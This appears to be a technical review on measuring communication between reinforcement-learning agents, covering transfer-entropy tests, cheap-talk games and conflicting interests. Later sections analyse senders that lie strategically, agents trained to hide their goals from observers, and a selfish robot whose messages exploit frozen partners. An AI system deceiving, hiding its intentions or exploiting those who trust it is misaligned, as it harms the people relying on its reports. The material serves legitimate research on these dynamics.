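Researchers had already tried to measure directed influence between agents without a message channel. In *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Barton, Waytowich and colleagues (2018) used convergent cross mapping, a method from ecology. If one predator influences another, the second predator's path should contain traces of the first's. The researchers therefore tried to reconstruct the first predator's positions from the second's, and checked whether accuracy improved as they used more of the recording.

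Three predators hunted a faster prey. Predators could appear coordinated only because they were all responding to the prey, so the researchers replaced one predator's behaviour with the motion of a double pendulum, which did not depend on the prey. Any remaining link had to come from the other predators responding to the replaced predator. The researchers found a strong influence among predators they had joined with simulated springs, and none among predators that only chased the prey. Predators trained by reinforcement learning earned the highest reward, 13.70 against 4.29 for the spring-linked predators and 1.85 for the chasers, but showed very little influence on one another.

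Barton and colleagues concluded that high reward does not guarantee coordination. But their test may underestimate coordination, because the predators trained with partners that hunted. They might respond to a partner that hunts but ignore one that swings like a pendulum.

In *Quantifying Long-Range Interactions and Coherent Structure in Multi-Agent Dynamics*, Cliff, Lizier and colleagues (2017) applied transfer entropy to simulated robot football. They conditioned on the ball's position, since players on both teams follow the ball. For each player, they identified the opponent whose movements most often gave the highest transfer entropy. Over 400 games between the teams Gliders and Cyrus, this opponent was the same Gliders defender for every Cyrus player, which revealed that Cyrus preferred to attack on one wing. Gliders strengthened its defence there, and its average winning margin rose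 from 1.55 to 1.80 goals.

These diagrams are useful for finding patterns but do not establish that any particular link is real. Each player gets an arrow for its highest value, even if that value is due to chance, because the researchers skipped significance tests to save computation. High transfer entropy was also not always good for a team. Gliders did better when its defenders responded more to the opposing attackers than the other side's defenders did, but worse when the team as a whole was more responsive. Transfer entropy would be high whether a player was marking an opponent well or chasing one helplessly.

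### Why learning breaks the surrogate test

Barton and colleagues measured their predators only after training had stopped. Recording agents during training poses a further problem because their behaviour drifts. They usually explore by taking random actions, and designers reduce the exploration rate as training proceeds.

Two agents that train in separate games and never meet can still have mutual information between their actions when the data are pooled over training. Suppose each agent steps left or right with equal probability in the first half of training and always steps right in the second. Within each half, their actions are independent. Over the whole of training, each agent steps left a quarter of the time, so independence would predict that both step left on 6.25% of steps. The true figure is 12.5%, because a left step by one agent means that training is in its first half, when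 the other agent steps left half the time. The pooled actions have 0.074 bits of mutual information. The transfer entropy, which also conditions on an agent's own previous action, is only slightly lower, at 0.069 bits.

The usual surrogate test does not detect this error. Shuffling one agent's actions over the whole record spreads its left steps evenly across training, which destroys the shared drift along with any real link. The shuffled scores are close to zero, so the observed score looks highly significant. Shuffling separately within each half keeps the left steps in the first half. The shuffled scores are then also about 0.07 bits, and the observed score no longer looks significant.

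### Agents that never met

*Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Papadopoulos and Psannis, 2026) measured how often the test gives the wrong result in two games where agents chose between two actions for 12,000 rounds. One was a social dilemma in which agents decided whether to contribute to a public good. The other was a race along a corridor in which the payoff depended on how many agents arrived together. The exploration rate fell from 1 to 0.02 over the first 7,823 rounds.

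For each of 100 random seeds, the researchers trained agents in six separate runs and formed 20 pairs of agents from different runs. This gave 2,000 pairs per game in which no information could have passed between the agents. They computed one-step transfer entropy for each pair and compared it with 200 shuffled versions at the 5% significance level. A sound test should therefore report a link in about 5% of pairs. The table gives the actual percentages.

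| Method | Dilemma, one learner | Dilemma, four learners | Race, four learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of training, ordinary shuffling | 100.00% | not reported | 99.95% |
| All of training, circular shifts | 100% | not reported | 98.2% |
| Last 4,000 rounds only | 3.05% | 8.20% | 11.8% |
| All of training, conditioning on time | 5.05% | 20.25% | 8.55% |
| All of training, shuffling within blocks | 5.25% | 9.80% | 5.50% |

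The ordinary test reported a link between almost every pair. A circular shift moves one agent's record later in time and wraps the end around to the beginning. It preserves the order of the actions but still moves the exploratory period away from the start of training, so it fails for the same reason as ordinary shuffling.

Dropping the first 8,000 rounds, when exploration was declining, worked in the one-learner dilemma but left more than twice the expected number of false links in the race. The shorter record does not explain the improvement, because with only the first 4,000 rounds, the ordinary test still reported links in 99.5% of pairs in the dilemma and 99.0% in the race.

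The other two remedies keep all the data and divide training into 32 blocks of 375 rounds. Shuffling within blocks changes only the comparison, as in the example with two halves. Conditioning on time also adds the block number to the transfer entropy formula. Papadopoulos and Psannis recommend the simpler method, shuffling within blocks, because it was the only one whose false-positive rate stayed at or below the expected level in both of their original games.

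That recommendation depends on how many agents were learning. In the original dilemma, each run had one learner playing against an agent that never contributed. When the researchers used four learners, as in the race, every remedy produced too many false links. The second case matters more for multi-agent research, where several agents usually learn together. Shuffling within blocks is still far better than the ordinary test, but it may still produce too many false links.

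Declining exploration was the main cause but not the only one, because learning itself makes behaviour drift. With a constant exploration rate, the ordinary test still reported links in 23.5% of pairs in the dilemma, and in 44.0% when the agents used neural networks instead of tables. Giving each agent its own schedule for reducing exploration did not help, and the test still reported links in 100% of pairs. Any gradual change in both records can produce a link, even if the agents do not change in step.

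The researchers confirmed this with random sequences that involved no agents. When the frequencies of the two values drifted, the test reported a link in every pair. When the frequencies stayed constant at the same average, it reported one in 5.8% of pairs.

Block length also matters. With four blocks, the false-positive rate in the dilemma was 78%, because behaviour still changed a lot within each one. With 16 to 256 blocks, it was close to the expected level. But when artificial sequences drifted quickly enough to change within a block, the rate rose to 31.75%.

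### Finding links that exist

The researchers also added real links of known strength, because a test that never detects a link would have no false positives. On a chosen share of steps, they replaced one agent's action with the other's previous action. The table shows how often each method detected the link in 200 pairs from the one-learner dilemma.

| Steps copied | Ordinary shuffling | Last 4,000 rounds only | Conditioning on time | Shuffling within blocks |
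|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4.5% | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 100% | 15.5% | 9.5% | 18.0% |
| 2% | 100% | 26.5% | 21.0% | 39.5% |
| 4% | 100% | 48.5% | 58.0% | 82.5% |
| 8% | 100% | 82.0% | 98.0% | 100% |

Ordinary shuffling reports a link whether or not one exists, so its perfect detection rate is uninformative. Among the other methods, shuffling within blocks detected the most links. When 4% of steps were copied, it found 82.5% of links, compared with 58.0% for conditioning on time. In the race, the rates were 89.0% and 61.0%. All the corrected methods missed most of the weakest links, so a negative result does not show that two agents are independent.

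Shuffling within blocks is less suitable for slow influences, because an influence that follows the same slow trend as training remains in the shuffled data and is counted as background. In another experiment, some agents ignored everything they observed and gradually changed how often they contributed, while learners in the same game could respond to the total number of contributions. Shuffling within blocks detected this influence in 43.17% of pairs, compared with 57.50% when using only the last 4,000 rounds.

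Score size alone cannot separate real links from false ones, because drift raises the scores of linked and unlinked pairs alike. In the dilemma, false links measured up to 0.0179 bits, while 5% of real links measured less than 0.0075 bits. A cutoff high enough to remove every false link would also have removed 21.7% of the real ones. Using only the last 4,000 rounds instead missed 7 of 600 real links, or about 1%.

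### Why a falling score need not mean less communication

Even without false links, a score can change during training for reasons unrelated to how well agents communicate. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, and transfer entropy cannot exceed the entropy of the listener's next action. These limits fall as the agents' behaviour becomes more predictable.

In the one-learner dilemma, average action entropy fell from 0.752 bits in the first 4,000 rounds to 0.190 in the next 4,000 and 0.083 in the last. An agent that has settled on one of two actions but still explores on 2% of rounds takes the other action on about 1%, which gives an entropy of 0.081 bits, so almost all the remaining variation was probably exploration. The low entropy also limited any score involving those late actions to less than about a tenth of a bit.

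The coordination score, which is the mutual information between message and guess, can fall even as communication improves. For example, a sender might report the result of a coin that lands tails only 1% of the time. Early in training, the sender picks messages at random and the listener follows 90% of them. Message and guess share 0.531 bits, but the messages carry no information about the coin. Later, the sender always reports the coin correctly and the listener always follows, yet message and guess share only 0.081 bits. The coordination score has fallen by 85%, while the information that the guess carries about the coin has risen from zero to 0.081 bits, the maximum possible for this coin.

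Dividing a score by its ceiling makes such changes easier to interpret. In this example, the score rises from 53% to 100% of the available information. Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent’s Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, found a similar reversal with a single agent reproducing a partly hidden pattern. As they hid the pattern more often, one of their measures fell in bits but rose as a share of the total information. The analyst should still report the original score and the entropies, because dividing by a very small entropy can make a trivial estimation error look large.

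### Measuring communication along a training curve

When following communication over training, it is safest to analyze each stage separately. The analyst saves the agents' policies at regular checkpoints, then runs each saved set on fresh episodes with learning turned off. Ingel and colleagues did this every 100 training steps, recording 20 episodes of 30 steps at each checkpoint. Because the policies are fixed during these episodes, differences between checkpoints reflect learning, apart from sampling error.

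Even with frozen policies, agents' behavior can change within an episode. They may search at first and later act on what they find, which can create the same kind of false link on a shorter time scale. For the surrogate test, the analyst should therefore pair one agent's record of a whole episode with the other agent's record of a different episode, so that step 5 is always compared with step 5. Papadopoulos and Psannis tried a related method across separate training runs, comparing agents only at the same round. The method produced false links in 1 of 30 tests in the dilemma and 2 of 30 in the race, but these are too few tests to establish its exact error rate.

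At each checkpoint, the analyst should measure signalling from the recorded episodes and listening by intervention, giving the listener every possible message even if the sender uses only one. Separate curves can show that a sender began reporting the coin long before the listener began responding to its messages, which a single coordination score would hide.

The analyst should also run the whole calculation on unrelated agents as a control, pairing the sender's messages from one training run with the listener's actions from another. About 5% of these pairs should test positive for a link at every checkpoint. If many more do, the agents' behaviour is still creating false links and the results for the real pairs are unreliable.

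Each curve should come with the entropies of the messages and actions, and the analyst should state whether the agents were still exploring during the test episodes. Several training runs are necessary. When Papadopoulos and Psannis trained the same kind of learner with 100 different seeds, the mutual information between its observations and actions ranged from 0 to 0.918 bits. An average would hide this spread, so plotting every run is better.

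Two checkpoints can have the same score even if the agents have switched codes between them. This is a particular concern when the agents' interests conflict and the code may keep changing. Pairing the sender from one checkpoint with the listener from the other will reveal the change, just as mixing partners from different training runs reveals incompatible codes.

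## How much information passes when interests conflict

In the basic coin game, both agents earn the same reward, so the sender gains by reporting the coin accurately. When the agents' interests differ, the sender may gain by concealing or exaggerating what it knows. How much information still passes depends on how far their interests diverge and whether they settle on a code or keep changing it.

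### A sender that wants to exaggerate

The standard model of partial conflict comes from the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, who published it in 1982. The sender sees a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and sends a message. The listener does not see θ and replies with a number y. Messages are cheap talk, and the rewards are

listener: −(y − θ)²

sender: −(y − θ − b)².

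The listener wants y to equal θ, while the sender wants it to exceed θ by a fixed bias b. For example, an adviser who earns commission might want a client to invest slightly more than is best for the client.

The sender cannot keep reporting exactly what it sees. If b is 0.1 and the listener believes every report, a sender that sees 0.5 reports 0.6. If the listener expects this and subtracts 0.1 from each report, the sender adds 0.2 instead, and so on.

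Coarse reports can be stable because they let the sender exaggerate only by a large jump. Suppose the sender reports only whether θ is below or above 0.3. The listener's best reply is the average of the values the message could mean, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A sender that sees 0.25 wants a reply of 0.35. The low reply misses this by 0.2 and the high reply by 0.3, so the sender does best to report "low" truthfully. The boundary has to be at 0.3 because a sender that sees exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two replies, and is therefore indifferent between them.

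The same condition applies at every boundary. If the class of values below a boundary a has width w and the class above has width v, the listener's replies are a − w/2 and a + v/2. The sender wants a + b, which must lie halfway between them, so v = w + 4b. Each class is therefore 4b wider than the one below it. If there are N classes and the lowest has width w, the widths add up to

Nw + 2bN(N − 1) = 1.

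Since w must be positive, N can be no larger than the largest whole number for which 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1.

| Bias b | Most classes possible | Information in bits | Listener's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 2.55 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 1.40 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 | 0.083 |

With a bias of b = 0.1, the sender reports "low" 30% of the time and "high" 70% of the time, so the message has an entropy of 0.88 bits. All 0.88 bits are information about θ, because θ determines the message. At a bias of 0.25 or more, only one class remains, so the messages convey no information about θ.

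These limits apply to equilibria, which are pairs of policies where neither agent can do better by changing only its own policy. They do not depend on how many messages the channel can carry, as long as there are enough for the classes. Garrido-Merchán therefore calls the result a hard limit "that no architecture can exceed". Agents may transfer less information than this maximum, because ignoring the channel is also an equilibrium at every bias.

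### Two learners that settle

Condorelli and Furlan (2024), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, tested how close learning agents come to the limit. θ takes one of six values (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1), and the sender has six messages and the listener 11 possible replies. Each agent learns from its own table of values, much like the learners in the coin game, and explores less and less until it almost stops. Condorelli and Furlan did 1,000 runs at each of 101 biases between 0 and 0.5.

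The limit changes when there are only six values. Suppose the sender sees 0.4 and the bias is less than 0.1. The sender then wants a reply below 0.5, which is closer to 0.4 than to 0.6, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. Exact reports are therefore an equilibrium, and they carry 2.585 bits. For larger biases, the indifference argument determines which groups of neighbouring values can share a message.

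| Bias | Group sizes in the most informative equilibrium | Bits | Bits in the second most informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.1, up to 0.15 | 1, 2 and 3 values | 1.459 | 0.918 |
| Above 0.15, up to 0.2 | 2 and 4 values | 0.918 | 0.650 |
| Above 0.2, up to 0.3 | 1 and 5 values | 0.650 | 0 |
| Above 0.3 | All 6 together | 0 | – |

Just below a bias of 0.1, this game allows almost three times as much information as the continuous one. To judge whether a measured score is high, an analyst should therefore calculate the limit for the exact game the agents played.

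All of the main runs settled, typically within a million rounds, and most reached an equilibrium. The message carried steadily less information about θ as the bias rose. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the agents ended at either the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative. They tended to drop to the second as the sender became nearly indifferent between the two.

At biases below 0.1, the agents transmitted much less information than the limit allows. They reported θ exactly only when the bias was almost zero. At a bias of about 0.05, they had already moved to the equilibrium with three groups, which carries 1.459 of the possible 2.585 bits. Agents that explored for longer came closer to the best equilibrium, so part of the shortfall came from how they learned rather than from the conflict of interest.

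Vocabulary size mattered only when there were too few messages. With nine messages instead of six, the sender learned to avoid the redundant ones. With three, the agents tended to settle on the most informative equilibrium that three messages allowed.

### A learner that never settles

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) reports a very different result with a similar sender. This sender also learns from a table of values, but it never stops exploring. The listener does not need to learn, because it always has access to the sender's current policy and gives the best reply to it. However, it cannot distinguish the sender's random exploratory messages from its other messages.

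The researchers proved that the sender's policy does not converge to any equilibrium if θ takes K evenly spaced values, the bias exceeds 1/(2(K − 1)), and the sender explores little enough. They also proved that if the policy did converge, it would have to be close to an equilibrium, so under these conditions it must keep changing.

They simulated the game with 21 values of θ and biases of 0.1 and 0.2, and every run ended in a cycle. The sender used one or more stable messages for groups of high values. Below these groups, nearly every value had its own message, but the messages kept changing places in a pattern the researchers call an "escalator":

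1. The sender learns to exaggerate, so for each low value it starts using the message that belonged to a higher one.
2. The lowest value's old message falls out of use, and the sender now sends it only when exploring.
3. Exploration is equally likely at every value, so this message tells the listener nothing, and the listener replies with the average, 0.5.
4. With a bias of 0.1, a sender that sees 0.4 wants exactly this reply. It adopts the abandoned message, which then becomes informative again, and the exaggeration continues.

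Both agents earned more on average than in the best equilibrium. The sender exaggerates, but the listener always knows the current code and corrects for it. By the time the sender has found a better code, the listener has adjusted again. Garrido-Merchán's limit therefore applies to agents that reach equilibrium, which learning agents may never do.

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen measured information by its effect on the listener's error:

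1 − (average squared error with messages) / (average squared error without messages).

They chose this over mutual information because some information has no effect on rewards. For example, suppose the sender uses one message for the two extreme values of θ, 0 and 1, and another for the 19 values in between. The message carries 0.454 bits about θ, but the average value is 0.5 in both cases, so the listener gives the same reply to either message and the mutual information between θ and the reply is 0 bits.

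Their results for a bias of zero show that communication can be imperfect even without a conflict. They ran 1,000 simulations that started with uninformative messages and 1,000 that started with perfectly informative ones. All ended with between 98.0% and 99.7% of the possible reduction in error. Because any message might be an experiment, the listener learns to reply slightly closer to 0.5 than the message indicates. When θ is near either end of its range, the sender compensates by exaggerating, and neighbouring values end up sharing a message.

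### Why the results differ, and what to measure

With six values, the threshold in the theorem is 0.1. The theorem therefore covers the same biases at which Condorelli and Furlan's agents settled, so the difference must come from how the agents learned. There are two likely causes:

- **Exploration:** Condorelli and Furlan's agents eventually almost stopped experimenting, so a sender no longer discovered that an unused message might get it a better reply. The sender in the 2026 study kept making such discoveries.
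- **The listener's speed:** Condorelli and Furlan's listener learned at the same rate as the sender. An immediate best reply makes codes less stable. If the sender uses two messages interchangeably for the same group of values, one will by chance accompany slightly higher values. The listener then replies to it with a slightly higher number, which attracts the sender at still higher values, and the group breaks up.

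Neither study changed one of these features while keeping the other fixed, so it is unclear which matters more. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen showed that their results still hold when the listener starts without knowing the sender's policy, as long as it learns much faster than the sender. They suspect that communication would be less informative if the listener learned more slowly.

Condorelli and Furlan's set-up is more like two programs that researchers train together and then freeze, while the 2026 set-up is more like a recommendation system that keeps learning from people who quickly adapt to it.

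Once agents have settled, the score is the same whenever the analyst measures it. Separate runs may still develop different codes, so Condorelli and Furlan relabelled the messages before comparing policies across runs.

When agents cycle through strategies, pooling data over time can hide all of the information that passes between them. Suppose the sender in the coin game now earns 1 when the guess is wrong, while the listener still earns 1 when it is right. The agents take turns switching to the best reply to each other's strategy, and every phase lasts equally long.

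| Phase | Message for heads | Guess after message 0 | Rounds the listener wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Heads | All |
| 2 | 1 | Heads | None |
| 3 | 1 | Tails | All |
| 4 | 0 | Tails | None |

Within each phase, the coin and the guess share 1 bit. In a log of all four phases, they share 0 bits, because heads occurs equally often with each guess. The same is true of the coin and the message, and of the message and the guess. Scoring each phase separately, as one would score checkpoints during training, and then averaging gives 1 bit.

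In this example, measuring at a single moment gives the correct amount of information but misleading rewards. The listener appears to win either every round or none, but over the whole cycle it wins half, which is no better than guessing.

### Neural networks and partial competition

Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) found in *Emergent Communication under Competition* that agents can learn to communicate if they compete only partly, although early experiments with neural networks had suggested that competing agents do not. Their agents played a version of the Crawford–Sobel game in which the possible values lie on a circle. Standard learning algorithms were enough for the agents to learn to communicate, and they communicated more when their interests were more closely aligned.

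This supports the general trend in a second type of learner. However, as Condorelli and Furlan point out, the equilibria of the circular game are unknown, so the results cannot show how close the networks came to the maximum.

### Common interest across thousands of games

In the Crawford–Sobel game, one number describes the whole conflict. Most games have no such number, since two agents may agree about the best action in one situation and disagree in another. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, devised a measure for games with three equally likely states, three messages and three actions. For each state, they counted the pairs of actions that the sender and listener rank in opposite orders. Three actions form three pairs, so

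C = 1 − (average number of opposed pairs per state) / 3.

C is 1 if the agents rank the actions identically in every state and 0 if their rankings are always reversed.

The researchers generated 1,500 games at each of the ten possible values of C, drawing rewards at random from the whole numbers between 0 and 99. They then searched each game by computer for an equilibrium in which the state and the listener's action have positive mutual information, which requires both an informative message and a listener that uses it.

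The share of games with such an equilibrium rose steadily with C. It didn't reach 100% even at C = 1, because in some games the same action is best in every state, so the listener has no use for messages. Some games with high common interest also had equilibria in which only 0.03 bits passed from state to action. The search method can miss equilibria, so the true shares may be higher than reported.

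At the other extreme, a few games with C = 0 had informative equilibria. The researchers give this example, with the sender's reward first in each pair:

| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5, 5 | 2, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Y | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 3, 0 |
| Z | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 0, 3 |

In one equilibrium, the sender sends 0 in state 1, 1 in state 3, and either one with equal probability in state 2. The listener takes action X after receiving 0. After receiving 1, it takes action Y two-thirds of the time and Z otherwise. The mutual information between state and action is 0.67 bits, out of a possible 1.58.

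The listener would prefer Z in state 1, but message 0 could also mean state 2, where Z would earn it nothing, so X is safer. X also suits the sender in state 1, earning it 5, almost as much as its favourite action would. The agents' interests therefore overlap in a way that C does not measure, because C depends only on the order of their preferences.

Godfrey-Smith and Martínez also tried a stricter measure that accounts for how each reward compares with the agent's average in that state. They again found an informative equilibrium with zero common interest. They do not claim that such an equilibrium exists in games where one agent's gain is always the other's loss.

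Neither agent benefits from the 0.67 bits. The sender averages 3 and the listener 3.33, the same as if the listener ignored the messages and always chose X. This equilibrium is fragile because the listener could stop using the messages without losing any reward.

### Information without an equilibrium

Agents may never reach an equilibrium even if one exists. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015), in *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, therefore simulated populations of senders and listeners in which more successful policies spread. This models evolution rather than individual reinforcement learning, but in both, success makes a policy more common. For each value of C, they ran 1,500 games from 1,000 random starting points each and checked whether the state and action shared more than 0.001 bits of information at the end.

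Again, the share of runs that ended with communication rose steadily with C. Its correlation with the earlier share of games that had an informative equilibrium was 0.999. At C = 1, communication never evolved in 165 of the 1,500 games, and each of these games had one action that was best in every state.

At C = 0, information was still passing at the end of about 10,000 of 500,000 runs (2%). None of these runs was approaching an equilibrium. Most had entered a cycle, and in one of these cycles the information stayed between 0.67 and 0.69 bits. Others looked chaotic, and in one of them the action revealed the state perfectly about half the time.

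The researchers attribute this mainly to agents taking turns exploiting each other, as in the coin game with opposed rewards. A listener must respond to messages to exploit what the sender reveals. The sender can then exploit that response by changing its code. The cycle they examined closely also had a more cooperative element, since one of the messages always ruled out a particular state.

These cases are rare and depend on the details of the model. When the researchers added mutation, so that policies occasionally changed at random, no run with C = 0 ended with communication. In Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen's game, by contrast, constant random exploration helped keep the cycle going. Random variation can therefore sustain or destroy communication, depending on the game and how the agents adapt.

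### Training an agent to share or hide its goal

In the games so far, the amount of information follows from how agents pursue their rewards. Designers can also control it directly. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained an agent that knows its goal and will later meet another agent that has to infer the goal by watching. There is no message channel, so the information passes through behaviour. The agent trains alone to maximise

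expected reward + β × I(action; goal | state).

The mutual information measures how much an agent's actions reveal about its goal. If β is positive, the agent gains reward for revealing its goal, which helps a partner, and if β is negative, it loses reward for revealing it, which hinders a rival. The designer has to know in advance whether the agent will meet a partner or a rival.

The program calculates the information the way Jaques and colleagues calculate their influence reward, but uses the goal instead of the message and the agent's own action instead of the listener's.

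Suppose an agent has two equally likely goals, left and right. Moving directly towards its goal earns a reward of 1 and reveals 1 bit about the goal. A third action earns 0.8 whichever goal the agent has, and reveals nothing.

| β (reward per bit) | Total for the direct action | Total for the neutral action | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | Direct |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | Direct |
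| −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Neutral |

With a β of −0.3, the agent gives up 0.2 of its reward to hide its goal. With a β of −0.1, the direct action would still score higher, at 0.9, so a weak penalty would not change the agent's behaviour.

This measure applies when the observer can see the agent's actions. If the observer sees only where the agent goes, as when a robot's motor commands are hidden, the relevant quantity is I(state; goal). This is harder to train on because the program has to count how often the agent visits each state under each goal.

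In two simple games, the second agent earned higher rewards when the first was trained to share its goal, and lower rewards when the first was trained to hide it. Both measures give an upper limit on what an observer could infer. If the information is zero, no observer can guess the goal better than chance from that behaviour alone, but an observer with a simple policy may fail to work out the goal even when the information is high.

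An agent trained with a positive β would also reveal its goal to a rival, because its policy does not depend on who is watching. The information it reveals then depends on how the designer trained it, not on whether its interests match the observer's.

### Inferring interests from information

Across many games, agents whose interests align more closely tend to exchange more information. An analyst usually has to infer how well one pair's interests match from how much information the pair exchanges, which is a much weaker inference.

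In the continuous Crawford–Sobel game, the number of message classes gives an upper limit on the bias. Rearranging the condition for N classes gives

b < 1 / (2N(N − 1)).

If two agents have settled on two classes, the bias must be less than 0.25. With three classes, it must be less than 0.083. For this calculation, the analyst must know the form of the rewards and check that the agents have reached an equilibrium. The calculation can give the wrong answer for agents that cycle.

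There is no corresponding lower limit. Agents with identical interests might use two classes because they have only two messages, or none because they never learned to use the channel. Garrido-Merchán argues that the channel capacities researchers report for agents with partly conflicting rewards measure how far those rewards diverge. This claim is too strong, because exploration and vocabulary also affect those capacities. At a bias of 0.05, Condorelli and Furlan's agents exchanged little more than half the information the game allowed.

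Changing the rewards provides better evidence. If an experimenter trains agents at several biases and keeps everything else the same, any change in how much information passes is an effect of the conflict. Condorelli and Furlan's main experiment does this, and it supports the claim that conflict reduces communication in their game.

Even then, the amount of information does not show who benefits from it. In another of their experiments, where lower values of θ were more likely than higher ones, communication raised the sender's earnings but lowered the listener's. The researchers had no convincing explanation, though they suspected that the listener sometimes had several equally good replies.

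## Reading the measures when a listener can be deceived

Communication can raise or lower a listener's reward, and information scores do not distinguish the two. Suppose the sender in the coin game always names the wrong side, sending 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The mutual information between the coin and the message is still 1 bit, the same as with an honest sender.

A listener that trained with an honest sender guesses heads after 0 and tails after 1, so it loses every round once the sender swaps the two messages. It would win half the rounds by guessing at random. Its guess still follows every message, so the causal influence of the messages is 1 bit, and the coin and the guess also share 1 bit. Both scores are at their maximum even though the listener earns nothing.

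If the listener keeps learning, it can discover the inversion and reverse every message, which earns it 1 per round. A sender that profits from wrong guesses then has to change again. If the sender lies with probability q, a listener that knows q can win a share 1 − q of rounds by trusting the messages or a share q by reversing them. The listener will choose the larger share and leave the sender with the smaller one, so the sender does best at q = 0.5, where the messages are random and carry 0 bits about the coin. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, makes the same point about any game of complete conflict. A listener would use an informative signal against the sender, and a sender would exploit a listener that responded to signals, so no information passes at equilibrium.

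In most games the conflict is only partial, and a sender that sometimes lies can still be worth believing. If it lies at random in 20% of rounds, its messages carry only 0.278 bits, but a listener that trusts them wins 80% of rounds.

### The value of a message to the listener

The value of a message to the listener is the reward it expects when it responds to the message, minus the best it could expect by ignoring it. If s is the state of the world, a the listener's actual action and r its reward, the average value is

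V = E[ r(s, a) ] − max over a′ of E[ r(s, a′) ],

where a′ is a single action that the listener would take in every round. In the coin game, the second term is 0.5. If the listener has observations of its own, the baseline is the best policy that uses those observations and no messages.

| Share of rounds with a lie | Coin and message, in bits | Value to a trusting listener | Value to a listener that has adapted |
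|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 20% | 0.278 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.278 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| All | 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

A sender that lies 20% of the time transmits as much information as one that lies 80% of the time. For a trusting listener, the value of the messages is positive with the first sender and negative with the second, so its sign distinguishes the two cases, which mutual information cannot do. A listener that has adapted to its sender never gets a negative value, because it could always ignore the messages. A negative value therefore shows that the listener's policy does not suit its current sender.

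Even when messages help, their value depends on more than how much information they carry. Suppose a sender always reports heads truthfully but reports 40% of tails as heads. It still lies in 20% of all rounds, and a trusting listener still wins 80%, but the messages now carry 0.396 bits instead of 0.278.

Messages can carry information that doesn't help any listener guess better. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time and the sender lies at random in 20% of rounds, the messages carry 0.105 bits about the coin. But even after a report of tails, heads still has a probability of 69%, so the listener does best to guess heads every time. A listener that trusts the messages wins 80% of rounds instead of 90%, so their value to it is −0.1.

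To estimate the value of messages in a more complex task, an analyst needs to know how much reward the listener could earn without them. Training a second listener from scratch with scrambled messages gives a fairer baseline than muting a trained listener, because muting can make the messages seem more valuable than they are.

### Whether influential messages must be useful

Jaques and colleagues argued that a message can influence a listener's actions only if it helps the listener earn reward. A listener can ignore a message, and in their experiments only rewards from the game shaped how agents chose their actions. If they are right, an analyst who has measured influence does not need to measure value separately.

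The argument is nearly right for a listener that always plays a best response to its current sender. Such a listener cannot lose on average by responding to messages, but it may not gain either. If it follows random messages in the coin game, it does no worse than by guessing, so it has no incentive to stop. The messages then have full influence on its actions without increasing its reward.

Messages that help the listener on average can still hurt it in some rounds. Suppose the sender profits from a wrong guess in 20% of rounds and from a right guess in the rest, and the listener cannot tell which kind of round it is in. The sender lies in the first kind and tells the truth in the second. The listener does best to trust every message and wins 80% of rounds, while the sender gets the guess it wants every time. Neither can gain by changing, so the lies can continue indefinitely. The value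 to the listener is +0.5 in the honest rounds and −0.5 in the rounds with lies, which averages +0.3.

Jaques and colleagues acknowledged that their argument may depend on repeated play. Their agents met repeatedly, so a sender that lied would lose its influence, but a liar might not lose influence in one-shot encounters. The example above shows that even in repeated play, a sender can keep its influence if it rarely lies.

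The listener must also still be learning, which means trying replies that used to fail. After long training with an honest sender, the coin-game listener that moves a value a tenth of the way towards each reward values following a message at about 1 and reversing it at 0. If the sender starts to lie every time, each loss cuts the value of following by a tenth. After 22 losses with the same message, that value is below 0.1, but it always stays above 0, the value of reversing, so the listener keeps following.

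The listener changes only after it tries the opposite guess by chance and wins, which raises the value of reversing to 0.1. If it tries the opposite guess 1% of the time, this takes about 100 rounds for each message. A listener that has stopped exploring will keep losing. A sender that moves to a new listener before the current one changes will never lose reward for lying.

### A selfish robot among frozen partners

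Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when listeners cannot adapt. They trained teams of simulated robots to cooperate on a grid, where nearby robots exchanged numerical messages based on what they saw. The researchers then replaced one robot with a selfish one and trained it to maximize its own reward while keeping the others' policies frozen. Finally, they let the others resume training.

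In two of the tasks, six robots earned reward for covering new cells, either across the whole map or only on its right-hand side. In the third, each of 16 robots had to reach its own goal without entering an occupied cell. The table gives the average return per robot.

| Task | Robots | No selfish robot | Selfish robot silent | Selfish robot sends messages | After the others retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
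| Whole map | Team | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| | Selfish | – | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Right-hand side | Team | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| | Selfish | – | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Reaching goals | Team | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |
| | Selfish | – | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

The selfish robot's messages more than doubled its own return and lowered the return of each of its frozen partners by between 12.7 and 19.1. The partners had learned to respond to messages because messages from cooperative robots helped them, and the selfish robot exploited that response. Silence is a reasonable baseline here because robots could hear only those within a set distance and were used to missing messages.

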